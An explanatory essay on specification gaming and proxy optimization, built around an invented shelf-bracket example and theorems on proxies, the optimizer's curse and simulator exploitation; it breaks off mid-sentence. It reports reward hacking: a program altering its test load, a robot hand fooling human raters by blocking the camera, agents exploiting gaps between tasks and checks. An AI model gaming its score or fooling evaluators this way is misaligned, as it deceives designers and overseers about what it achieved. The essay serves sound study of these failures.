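# Narrow objectives, rich search spaces and the exploitation of what designers did not model

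## Objectives, search spaces and the parts of the world a designer leaves out

An optimizer is a procedure that compares candidates under a scoring rule and keeps the ones that score best. The candidates may be shapes for a machine part, settings for a chemical process, moves in a game or pieces of software. Some optimizers are a few lines of arithmetic. Others imitate natural selection, copying and mutating the better candidates over many generations, and some of the most recent are AI systems that write and run programs. People use optimizers to find results that nobody would have reached by hand, but optimizers also find high-scoring results that nobody wanted, with some property the rule's designer had never thought about.

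Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. By 2020 researchers had collected around 60 such cases in AI alone, according to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). An obvious precaution is to set a small, well-defined objective, which ought to leave less room for surprises than an open-ended one. An invented example can introduce the terms needed to discuss whether it does.

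### A bracket that holds 20 kilograms

Suppose a furniture designer wants a plastic bracket for a wall shelf. She writes a program to search for the lightest bracket that holds 20 kg. She cannot print and load thousands of brackets, so the program tests them in a simulator, which calculates how a shape bends and breaks under load. Each bracket has to fit in a box 200 mm high, 200 mm deep and 30 mm wide. The program divides the box into 1 mm cubes and can fill each cube with plastic or leave it empty. The simulator fixes the back of the bracket to a wall, hangs 20 kg from the front end for one simulated minute, and reports whether anything breaks or sags by more than 2 mm. A bracket that fails gets no score, and among those that pass, lighter ones score higher.

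The *objective* is the rule that gives each candidate a score. This one is narrow because it depends only on whether a bracket passes and what it weighs. A bracket that has sharp corners, or one that droops after a year, would score the same as any other bracket that passes and weighs the same.

The *search space* is everything the optimizer can try, whether or not the designer thought of it. The box holds 1.2 million cubes, each full or empty, so there are 2^1,200,000 possible brackets, a number with about 361,000 digits. The designer has pictured perhaps a few dozen of them, all L shapes with a diagonal prop underneath, some thicker or thinner and maybe some with holes.

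Textbooks keep the objective and the search space apart. Osborne, in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, writes an optimization problem as

max f(x) subject to x ∈ S,

where f is the objective function and S is the set of allowed choices. Someone who knows only f cannot work out S from it. If the designer will take any bracket that scores at least some level c, the brackets open to her are

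{x ∈ S : f(x) ≥ c}.

The *solution set* is all the candidates in the search space that score at or above a required level. If that level is "passes the test and weighs no more than 60 g", the members can still differ in how they look and in how they fail once somebody puts books on them.

The designer wants a bracket that will carry a customer's books for ten years. The load-test score is a *proxy* for that, a measurable stand-in. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, makes the same distinction for AI systems that automate research. He writes q for the true quality of a result and e for the evaluator that the system optimizes in its place, and he assumes that q cannot be computed in practice.

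Designers often have to use proxies. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *AI Finds A Way*. The real goal may be reached too rarely for a program to learn from it, or it may be hard to state exactly, as with a suitably polite tone. Their example of the first is the dungeon game NetHack, which a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. Wins are so rare that researchers commonly train programs on the game's running score instead. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters.

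*Optimization pressure* is how hard a search pushes the score up. Comparing more candidates, for example, increases it. The search doesn't have to find the best candidate; *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) counts any search that tends to move toward higher-scoring candidates as optimizing. More pressure can change the kind of result as well as the score. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, where a poorer algorithm would have missed it and stayed closer to the designer's intent.

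The last of these terms, *unmodeled degree of freedom*, means something the optimizer can vary or use that the designer's picture of the task leaves out. The bracket problem has several. The box extends above the shelf as well as below it, though the designer only pictured material below. Plastic under a steady load stretches slowly over months, but the test lasts a minute. The simulator might also treat two cubes that touch only along an edge as firmly joined, when in a printed bracket they would snap apart. The designer overlooked these things rather than considering and dismissing them. Krakovna and colleagues write that such assumptions are more likely "details that simply never occurred to the designer".

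### Inventions and exploits

Suppose the program runs for a week and its best designs fall into three families. The first bracket weighs 41 g and replaces the prop with a tie that runs from high on the wall down to the front of the shelf and holds it up from above. The tie can be much thinner than a prop because it only has to resist a pull, whereas a long thin prop buckles when pushed. The second weighs 33 g and is so slender that the plastic is loaded close to its limit. It holds 20 kg for a minute, but the shelf would slope by the following spring. The third weighs 19 g and is made of cubes that meet only at their edges, so it would crumble when it came off the printer.

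The designer is delighted with the first and rejects the other two, but the scores rank the three in reverse order. The program has only the score to go on, and all three candidates use something she did not model. An *exploit* is a candidate that scores well in a way the designer would reject on seeing it. An *invention*, as the term is used here, is one that scores well in a way she did not foresee but accepts.

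The two exploits call for different repairs. The simulator models the slender bracket correctly, so the fault lies in the score, which depends on only one minute of a bracket's life. The simulator models the lace incorrectly. Finding candidates that look good only because a simulator or learned model is wrong about them is called *model exploitation*. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases in much the same way. Researchers usually have to revise the score when it is at fault, and fix bugs or enforce limits that had been implicit when the environment is under-constrained. They add that the boundary is fuzzy, because the score and the environment specify the task jointly. For example, the designer could deal with the lace by deducting points for edge-only contacts, without changing the simulator.

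If the program can write to files on the computer that runs the test, it could also change the load in the settings from 20 kg to 2 kg. This is a clear case of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Usage varies, and Dharna and colleagues apply the term to every kind of exploit described here.

Real optimizers produce the same mixture. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played an unusual move on the fifth line from the edge in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Players learn as children to make that type of move on the third or fourth line, and some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals have since taken up ideas from such programs. In another case, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the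 height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues place the two results on one spectrum and write that they have no objective way to tell them apart.

People can see that the flipped block is not a stack because they already know what the designers wanted. The reward did not contain that knowledge, and according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learning program optimizes the reward its designers implemented, not the intent they imagined. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman and colleagues (2020) compare the experience to stories in which a genie grants a request literally. Whether the result counts as a failure can also depend on the purpose of the person judging it. Krakovna and colleagues remark that finding a loophole is a good sign for someone who only wants to know how good a learning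 algorithm is.

A designer's approval can also be exploited when it is used as the score. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people judge short video clips. The program learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people's approval had become another proxy because it depended on how the scene looked from one angle. So "on seeing it", in the definition of an exploit, has to mean seeing how the score came about, since seeing the result may not be enough.

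Even with a complete record of an agent's actions, it can be hard to tell whether the agent attempted an exploit. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks for AI agents, includes an audit of how the agents earned their scores. The audit counts an action as an attempted exploit only when the commands themselves show its purpose, and every counted finding was checked by hand. It still lists eleven borderline cases that it did not count, including an agent's brief edit to a local build script. Written criteria help, but one of the audit's criteria is exploiting "gaps between the task and its checks", which a reviewer can apply only by knowing what the task was meant to be.

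### Three ways to be narrow

When people call a task narrow, they may mean that the objective scores few features. This is the sense Skalse and colleagues have in mind when they discuss making a reward "narrower" by leaving terms out. They may instead mean that the optimizer can reach few candidates. Or they may mean that the search gets little time, few resources or a short planning horizon, which is how far ahead it looks before judging a step. The designer can change any one of these and leave the other two alone:

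| Version of the bracket problem | What the score depends on | What the program can vary | Brackets tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | load test, weight | 1.2 million cubes | 1 million |
| Broader objective | load test, weight, sag after a year, a sideways knock, sharp edges, printing cost | 1.2 million cubes | 1 million |
| Smaller search space | load test, weight | thickness, prop angle and prop width of an L-shaped bracket, 100 settings each | 1 million |
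| Less search | load test, weight | 1.2 million cubes | 50 |

In the third version, the program can produce neither the lace nor the tie. In the fourth, both are still in the search space, but the program is very unlikely to find them in 50 tests. A short planning horizon has a similar effect. If the program built each bracket strip by strip and kept a strip only if it immediately raised the score, it would never keep the first half of a tie, which adds weight and holds nothing until the second half is in place.

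Akhbari's notation also separates the evaluator, the operations each agent may use and the budget. In one of his examples, AI agents used a tool for running tests to get the answers directly. Removing that tool reduces what the agents can reach without changing the scoring formula.

Sometimes the budget also limits the search space. Testing any bracket uses the same amount of the budget, so a small budget only lowers the odds of finding a particular one. In Akhbari's systems, a candidate is a whole run of reading, coding and experimenting, and the search cannot reach a run that needs more than the budget.

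The boat-racing game CoastRunners illustrates how an exploit can depend on the environment as well as the objective. Researchers trained a program on the in-game score, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove its boat in circles there, even though the boat caught fire and hit other boats. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without having to finish the race. Dharna and colleagues think it unlikely that the program would have learned to circle if the targets had been placed slightly differently or there had been no lagoon. They conclude that one cannot analyse the reward function alone.

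### The question

If a designer narrows only the objective, replacing the rule f with a rule g that depends on fewer features, S and the amount of search stay fixed. Does the solution set {x ∈ S : g(x) ≥ c} then have fewer members than {x ∈ S : f(x) ≥ c}, and in particular fewer that the designer would reject?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values. This is close to the opposite of the everyday expectation that a modest request brings a modest range of results. The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* quotes Russell's warning, adds that its truth is not immediately obvious, and suggests that things might be different if the scored variables need only reach plausible values. For the shelf, this would mean asking for any bracket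 under 60 g instead of the lightest one.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the matter. Mathematical results settle it where their assumptions hold. Conceptual arguments address capable AI systems that nobody has yet built. Case reports and incidents establish that something can happen, but seldom how often. Measuring rates and sizes requires experiments, which people have run on physical circuits, robots that learned in simulation, optimizers working against learned models, and AI agents in test environments. Engineers who use optimizers daily have also recorded the precautions they found necessary.

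## What a narrower objective does to the set of solutions in theory

Suppose a design consists of 20 yes/no choices, such as whether a bracket has a rib or a rounded corner. That makes 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible designs. An objective that checks five of the choices for a particular answer leaves the other 15 open, so 2^15 = 32,768 designs pass. Adding a sixth check halves that to 16,384. If the designer instead keeps the five checks and fixes ten of the unchecked choices before the search starts, only five choices stay open and 32 designs pass.

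The same pattern holds for any search space S and any list of requirements R1, …, Rm. A candidate that meets all m requirements also meets the first m − 1 of them, so

{x ∈ S : x meets R1, …, Rm} ⊆ {x ∈ S : x meets R1, …, Rm−1}.

Dropping a scored feature therefore never shrinks the solution set. Adding a requirement never enlarges it, and an instruction to an AI agent can serve as an added requirement if the agent follows it. Removing candidates from the search space also never enlarges the solution set, whatever the objective, because if S′ is a part of S, every solution in S′ was already a solution in S.

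The rule about dropping features assumes that each feature is a requirement. Some objectives add up points instead. If a bracket can earn up to 10 points for strength and 10 for looks, and needs 12 to pass, then no bracket can pass once looks are dropped. The designer would have to lower the pass mark, and the size of the new solution set would depend on how far she lowered it.

A smaller solution set isn't necessarily a better one. Suppose the designer cares about eight of the 20 choices: the five she checks and three she forgot. Of the 32,768 designs that pass, 4,096 have all eight right, and she would reject the other 28,672. A sixth check on one of the forgotten choices removes 16,384 designs, all of them bad. A sixth check on a choice she doesn't care about also removes 16,384, but takes out half the good designs along with half the bad ones. Fixing ten of the unchecked choices in advance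 leaves only 32 designs. If those ten include the three she forgot, the 32 are all good if she happens to set those three correctly and all bad if she sets any of them wrongly.

Unlike a check, a limit on the search space can cover features that nobody thought of. For example, restricting the bracket program to L shapes ruled out edge-only contacts before the designer knew they were a problem, but it also ruled out the tie, which she would have liked.

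### Raising the required score

Raising the level c also shrinks the solution set, but the solutions that remain can be worse. In an invented example, 500 legitimate designs score between 60 and 90, and three exploits score 120. With a required score of 60, all 503 designs pass, and a designer who picks one at random has about a 0.6 percent chance of getting an exploit. With a required score of 100, only the three exploits pass. A search for the highest score also returns an exploit.

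This happens because the exploits outscore every honest design. If one honest design scored 130, a required score of 125 would remove the exploits. But exploits often have an advantage because they can sacrifice something the score doesn't measure. The slender bracket, for example, saved weight by sacrificing resistance to slow sagging. Errors in the simulator can give exploits a further advantage.

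### Unscored features and a shared budget

The number of solutions does not determine which one an optimizer will pick. Stuart Russell's warning, mentioned earlier, is about that choice. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment published on Edge.org on 14 November 2014, he wrote that an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and compared the result to the stories of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice.

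The word "often" is needed because, if a variable has no connection to the score, optimizing the score doesn't favor extreme values of that variable over middling ones. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) connects scored and unscored features by assuming that they draw on the same limited resources.

In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, s1 to sL, and a person's utility U(s) rises with each of them. A robot changes the state on her behalf, but it optimizes a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and rises with each of those. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C rises with every attribute, and each attribute i also has a lower bound b_i. The utility, proxy and cost functions are all continuous. The robot moves the state gradually, always through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as it can get.

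Their Theorem 1 is that if the state settles, every unscored attribute ends at its lower bound. To see why, suppose an unscored attribute were still above its lower bound. The robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy score. This would free resources that the robot could use to raise a scored attribute a little. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the optimization could not have ended at the old state.

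Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, a constraint that represents the limits on users' attention and space on the page. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

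For example, suppose all the lower bounds are zero and the site starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with the attributes in the order just given. The squares add up to 90 and the utility is 18. The table shows one path the robot could take from there.

| Ad revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
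| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the robot uses up the spare budget and everybody gains. It then trades diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement, which still helps until all four attributes equal 5. True utility peaks there at 20. After that, the proxy score keeps rising while true utility falls to about 14.1, lower than at the start.

### How lower bounds cap the loss

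The site loses only about 3.9 compared with the start because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. These lower bounds limit the search space, and changing them changes the result even with the same objective. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 4, the robot would end with 5.8 for each scored attribute and a utility of 19.7, which is better than the start.

The example cannot show what happens with lower bounds below zero, because a more negative number has a larger square and would use up more of the budget. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical critique of the model, gives a two-attribute example that avoids this difficulty. A state (x, y) is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, the true utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The true optimum has both attributes at about 3.32 and is worth 6.64. The proxy optimum is worth 4.25 if the lower bound on y is 0,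 about −5.7 if the bound is −10, and about −95.7 if it is −100. Lowering the bound from 0 to −100 raises the proxy by less than 0.08. The robot gives up a large amount of y for this tiny gain in x because its objective does not include y.

Theorem 2 in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper gives the exact condition for losses without limit. Ignore the lower bounds for a moment, and take all the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u to the person:

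{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}.

The condition is that this set is compact for every number u, meaning that the set contains its own boundary and every attribute stays within finite limits inside it. The condition holds if and only if, for every u, every proxy of the kind described and every unscored attribute k, there is some level B such that, whenever the lower bound b_k is below B, fully optimizing the proxy takes the true utility to u or lower.

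To see why compactness leads to the loss, fix a value of u. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states worth at least u has the highest proxy score among them. If attribute k can go low enough, the robot can lower k from that state and use what this frees up to raise the proxy score further. Any feasible state with a proxy score above that maximum must be worth less than u, and the robot eventually reaches such states and stays there.

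The paper loosely describes the condition as meaning that a large enough change in any direction is either infeasible or undesirable. The condition holds, for example, when total cost and total utility are sums over the attributes, costs never become negligible, and each attribute yields less utility per unit of resource as it grows.

### When the assumptions fail

Neth argues that this condition is too weak because it does not guarantee any loss when the lower bounds are high. In his example with a lower bound of 0 on y, a robot that starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, ends with a utility of 4.25, so optimizing the proxy has helped. He also argues that the condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that cannot fall below some minimum. Compressing x + y into a scale from 0 to 1 keeps all the states in the same order, so the robot's behavior is the same and just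 as bad by the person's ranking, but the condition no longer holds.

Neth proposes a condition on the starting state. Some unscored attribute must start above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound must be worse than the starting state. Theorem 1 then implies that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. The recommendation example with lower bounds of zero meets the condition, since the best state with no community well-being is worth 17.3, less than the 18 at the start. Someone applying the condition to a real problem would need to know at least an unscored attribute's starting level, its lower bound, and whether every feasible state at that bound is worse than the start. Neth also notes that these results concern the long run and do not show how quickly things get worse.

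Sometimes the unscored attribute goes to its lower bound and no harm follows. In Neth's example, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, the person's true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. A unit of y adds twice as much true utility as a unit of x, and both count equally toward the limit, so setting x to its lower bound and y as high as the constraint allows maximizes both the proxy and the true utility.

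A more basic assumption is that scored and unscored attributes compete. In the bracket search, resistance to slow sagging competes with the score because it takes more plastic, and added weight lowers the score. The colour of the plastic probably does not compete. In the recommendation example, the competition would disappear if the budget were split in two, so that the squares of ad revenue and engagement quality could add up to 28 and the squares of diversity and well-being to 72. The robot could then no longer raise revenue by lowering diversity, and the proof of Theorem 1 would fail at that step. The highest possible proxy score, about 7.5, would be compatible with a true utility of 19.5 if diversity and well-being each stayed at 6, and with a true utility of 7.5 if both were zero.

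Without competition, the objective favors neither lowering nor preserving the unscored attributes. A robot that changes only what raises its score would leave them at 6. A program that generates whole candidates at random and keeps the highest scorer could return almost any values for them. The solution set still contains all the bad states, but the optimizer has no particular tendency to pick them.

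Unscored qualities can even benefit from effort spent on scored ones. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) study an AI agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among several kinds of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. They remark that an unscored quality can "free-ride" in this way, for example when careful reasoning improves both the accuracy and the coherence of an answer. They expect this to reduce but not end the neglect of unscored qualities as long as the overlap is imperfect.

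Their main result is milder than Theorem 1, because their agent gives some weight to what the designer wants. It builds on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, that people shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide between two equally valuable qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split is 50 and 50, for a total of 14.1. If the evaluation covers only one quality, and the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and to the designer's true objective, it will spend 80 units on the scored quality and 20 on the other. The total drops only to 13.4. As the agent weights the evaluation more heavily, its effort on the unscored quality approaches zero.

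### Scoring every feature

Including every attribute a person cares about in the objective may not prevent a bad outcome. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine proxies that rise with every such attribute but may trade them off at different rates than the person would. They prove that if a bounded set of feasible states contains one that is worth η or less to the person, and in which no attribute can rise without another falling, then some proxy of this kind will lead an optimizer to an outcome worth η or less. In their example, an AI agent running a restaurant has an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

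In the recommendation example, a proxy that scores all four attributes but weights ad revenue and engagement quality ten times as heavily as diversity and well-being has an optimum worth about 15.5 to the designers. That is only a little more than the 14.1 they got when the proxy ignored diversity and well-being. Requiring each of those two to be at least 4, with no credit for exceeding that, gave 19.7. Adding a requirement can therefore help more than adding terms with the wrong weights, because it can rule out the bad states altogether.

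Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that are correct about nearly everything. In one example, a railway junction has two switches and four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The setting worth 0 makes two trains crash. If a proxy agrees with people about the other three settings but gives the crash a value of 1, an optimizer will choose the crash. They prove that for any finite set of states to which people assign different values, and none of which people consider perfect, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can lead an optimizer to the worst one. If the states form a continuum, no limit on the frequency and size of a proxy's errors rules this out, short of requiring perfect agreement.

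These results show that bad proxies exist, but the authors make clear that they do not show how likely one is. The proof for continuous states adds a thin spike of proxy value at the worst state, which the authors concede is not a particularly natural construction. Estimating the likelihood would require knowing how training produces proxies. They recommend limiting optimization pressure, for example with a quantilizer, which picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of the options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In the earlier example with 503 designs, drawing at random from the top 50 would give a 6 percent chance of an exploit, while taking the highest-scoring design would guarantee one.

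### Limiting what the optimizer can do

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that their problem disappears if the robot has to keep every unscored attribute at its starting value and the proxy matches the person's utility for changes in the scored attributes. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain for the person. On the recommendation site, the robot would stop at the second row of the table, with a utility of 19.5. The objective still covers only two attributes, and the improvement comes entirely from restricting the states the robot can reach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this would be difficult in practice because the unscored attributes may be numerous and unknown.

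They also consider letting the person change the proxy as the robot works. At each stage, the proxy covers the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resource. At (3, 3, 6, 6) these are ad revenue and engagement quality, and scoring them helps until all four attributes equal 5. The guarantee requires that the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for the person to react. Neth objects that the person would have to be able to measure all the attributes, and people usually use a proxy because they can't.

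Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a related conclusion about fixed objectives that score outcomes. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with such an objective produces catastrophic outcomes unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what she wants. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. They conclude that avoiding catastrophe then requires limiting the agent's capabilities, and that the right limit also gives valuable results. The recommendation example also has a right amount of optimization, which takes the site to (5, 5, 5, 5). The proxy score doesn't indicate when to stop, because it rises as steadily before that point as after it.

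## Why optimizing inside an imperfect model overstates results

In the recommendation example, the robot always computed its proxy score correctly. Most optimizers have only estimates from a simulator, a learned model or a noisy test. A search that keeps the candidate with the highest estimate tends to keep one whose estimate is too high, even when the estimates are right on average.

### Picking the winner picks the errors

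Suppose the shelf designer compares 1,000 brackets of equal weight to find the strongest. She doesn't know that all of them would break at 22 kg. The simulator's estimates have normally distributed random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 kg. If she chose one bracket before seeing the estimates, its estimate would be correct on average, at 22 kg. But the highest of the 1,000 estimates will average about 25.2 kg, and the extra 3.2 kg is all error.

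| Equally good candidates compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The three-candidate case comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper on decision analysis. The curse is that people who take value estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed. The other rows follow from the same calculation.

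When the brackets differ in true strength, part of the winner's lead is real. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to some of their simulation results, confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. If the brackets' true strengths vary around 22 kg with a standard deviation of 1 kg, the same as for the estimation errors, the bracket with the highest estimate out of 1,000 has, on average, an estimate of 26.6 kg and a true strength of 24.3 kg. The search finds an unusually strong bracket, but its estimated strength is on average 2.3 kg too high.

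Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In the bracket example, it pulls each estimate toward the group average:

adjusted estimate = 22 + [v / (v + e)] × (estimate − 22),

where v is the variance of the true strengths and e is the variance of the errors. Here both are 1, so the correction halves the winner's lead and brings 26.6 kg down to 24.3 kg.

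The correction can also change which bracket ranks first. Suppose 900 of the brackets are L shapes and 100 are odd shapes. The simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 kg for the L shapes and 3 kg for the odd shapes. The true strengths vary as before in both groups.

| | Best-looking L shape | Best-looking odd shape |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 25.6 kg | 29.9 kg |
| Average true strength | 24.9 kg | 22.8 kg |

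A program that uses the uncorrected estimates will almost always pick an odd shape, because the errors are largest for odd shapes. The correction would favor the L shape only if the designer knows that the simulator is less accurate for odd shapes. If she assumed an error of 0.5 kg for every bracket, all the estimates would shrink by the same proportion and the odd shape would still rank first. She is unlikely to know that the errors are larger when they come from a degree of freedom she did not model.

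Rerunning the simulator won't correct errors that come from its equations, because it will repeat them. A test with independent errors, such as loading a printed copy of the winning design, would give an unbiased estimate of its performance.

Narrowing the objective can reduce this kind of overestimate somewhat. If a score adds estimates of strength and stiffness, each with an independent error of 1 point, the total has an error of about 1.4 points, and dropping either estimate reduces it to 1. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good candidates is still overrated by 3.2 points. Comparing only 10 candidates would cut that to 1.5.

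### The bias in simulated training

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) defines a similar bias for robots that learn in simulation. A robot follows a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, with adjustable settings θ. The simulator has parameters ξ, such as masses and friction, whose real values are uncertain. J(θ, ξ) is the expected score of policy θ in a simulator with parameters ξ.

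Ideally, the optimizer would maximize the average of J(θ, ξ) over all plausible values of ξ. In practice, it draws n values at random and maximizes the average over those:

Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) × [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)].

Training across randomly varied simulators in this way is called *domain randomization*. The *simulation optimization bias* is

b = E[max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ)] − max over θ of E[J(θ, ξ)],

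where E means the average over random draws of ξ. The first term is the score that the optimizer reports on average for the policy it picks. The second is the best average score that any policy really has.

The bias cannot be negative, because by Jensen's inequality the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. To see why, let θ* be the policy with the highest true average score. For any draw of simulators, the highest value of Ĵₙ is at least Ĵₙ(θ*), since the optimizer could have picked θ*. Averaging over all possible draws turns the highest value of Ĵₙ into the first term of b, and Ĵₙ(θ*) into the true average score of θ*, which is the second term.

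Suppose a robot can shuffle or stride, and the floor is equally likely to be slippery or rough. Shuffling scores 10 on a slippery floor and 0 on a rough one, and striding does the reverse, so each gait averages 5. An optimizer that samples one floor will pick the gait that suits it and report a score of 10, which is 5 too high. With two sampled floors the average reported score is 7.5, with four it is 6.9, and with 100 it is 5.4.

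Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected reported score never rises as the number of simulators, n, grows. A policy's average score over n + 1 simulators equals the mean of n + 1 smaller averages, each leaving out one simulator. An optimizer could choose a different policy for each smaller average if it worked on them separately, but it has to choose a single policy for the full average. The highest full average therefore can't exceed the mean of the highest smaller averages.

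In one illustration, a catapult is about to launch a person straight up, on either Mars or Venus. The person wants to fly as low as possible and can adjust the spring, but doesn't know which planet it is. With 30 sampled planets, the bias in height was about 0.9 m.

The bias compares the reported score with the best possible true score, but the chosen policy's true score may be lower than the best. Muratore and colleagues call that shortfall the *optimality gap*. Disappointment in Smith and Winkler's sense is the bias plus the average gap. The gap is zero in the shuffling example because both gaits are equally good.

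Muratore and colleagues use an estimate of the gap to decide when to stop training, and they tried this method on two real balancing machines. The statistical guarantee covers only conditions drawn from the same distribution as the training simulators. If every sampled simulator treated edge-only contacts as firm joints, varying the stiffness of the plastic a thousand times would not reveal the flaw in the lace bracket.

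### When a model reverses a ranking

A simulator that added 3 kg to every bracket's strength would overstate the result, but the designer would still choose the strongest bracket. A model does more harm when it ranks a worse candidate above a better one. The May 2026 paper *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation in terms of this kind of reversal.

The paper concerns transition models, which give the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. J_T(π) is the expected total reward of policy π if transition model T is correct, with later rewards counting for less. For a given reward and set of policies, two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

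J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

If T is the real world and T′ is a simulator, then policy π performs better in the real world, but policy π′ scores higher in the simulator. This definition adapts Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, in which two reward functions, rather than two transition models, rank the policies in opposite orders.

The main result applies to any two models that are non-trivial, meaning that neither gives every policy the same value, and non-equivalent, meaning that they do not rank all the policies in the same order. Two such models are exploitable if the set of policies contains an open subset, which is a region where every action has some chance of being taken and the probabilities can all shift slightly in any direction. Such regions exist among the policies within any fixed positive distance of the best score, and among policies that take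 one action 99 percent of the time, so limiting the search to good or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem.

Part of this is true by definition. If two models rank policies differently, they must disagree about some pair. Either they rank the pair in opposite orders, or one model has a preference and the other rates the two policies equally. The theorem shows that the disagreements can't all be of the second kind. Its proof also finds a reversed pair in every open region, so even if the designer only knows of a disagreement about poor policies, the models also rank some near-optimal policies in opposite orders.

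The proof uses gradients. The gradient of a policy's value is the direction of change that increases it fastest. Suppose a warehouse robot has two adjustable probabilities, p for taking a short cut and q for slowing down on wet floors. Near the current policy, the simulated score rises by 3 points per unit of p and 1 point per unit of q, while the real score rises by 1 point per unit of p and 3 points per unit of q. Raising either probability therefore increases both scores. But if the optimizer raises p by 0.02 and lowers q by 0.03, the simulated score rises by 0.03 and the real score falls by 0.07, so the old and new policies are a reversed pair.

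A step like this exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions. To avoid reversals, the gradients must point the same way throughout the region, and the paper proves that the two models then rank all the policies identically.

The reversal can be tiny, though. If the real rates were 2.9 and 1 instead of 1 and 3, the simulator would be nearly right. Raising p by 0.01 and lowering q by 0.0295 would then raise the simulated score by only 0.0005 and lower the real one by the same amount.

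### Finite sets of policies

Choosing from a short list of policies, which contains no open region, offers some reassurance for reward functions. Skalse and colleagues found that, given a finite list and a reward function, there is always another non-trivial reward function that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. The 2026 paper adds a minor condition that the original theorem left out, and shows that transition models have no matching guarantee.

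The counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies. In each state, one action earns a point and the other earns nothing. The first policy always takes the rewarded action, the second never does, and the third does so in only one state. The first policy ranks highest and the second lowest under every transition model, so all models rank the three policies identically. No two models can therefore have rankings that differ harmlessly.

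The counterexample rules out a general theorem, but it does not show that finite lists are exploitable, because this list is safe. Some other lists are exploitable. If the real floor is slippery and the simulated floor is rough, a list containing only shuffling and striding is enough to produce a reversal. The paper leaves open whether any simple condition separates lists that allow harmless differences from lists that do not.

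### A safe planning horizon

Since small reversals are nearly unavoidable, the paper also asks when large ones are impossible. It calls two models ε-exploitable if some pair of policies is reversed by more than ε in both models. The answer depends on two quantities:

- The model error δ is the largest difference between the two models' predictions for any single state and action. It is a total variation distance, which is the most by which the two models can disagree about the probability of any event, and runs from 0 to 1.
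- The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which each step's delay reduces the value of a reward. With γ = 0.9, for example, the effective horizon is 10 steps. Rewards after the tenth step still count, but progressively less.

If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the effective horizon is at most

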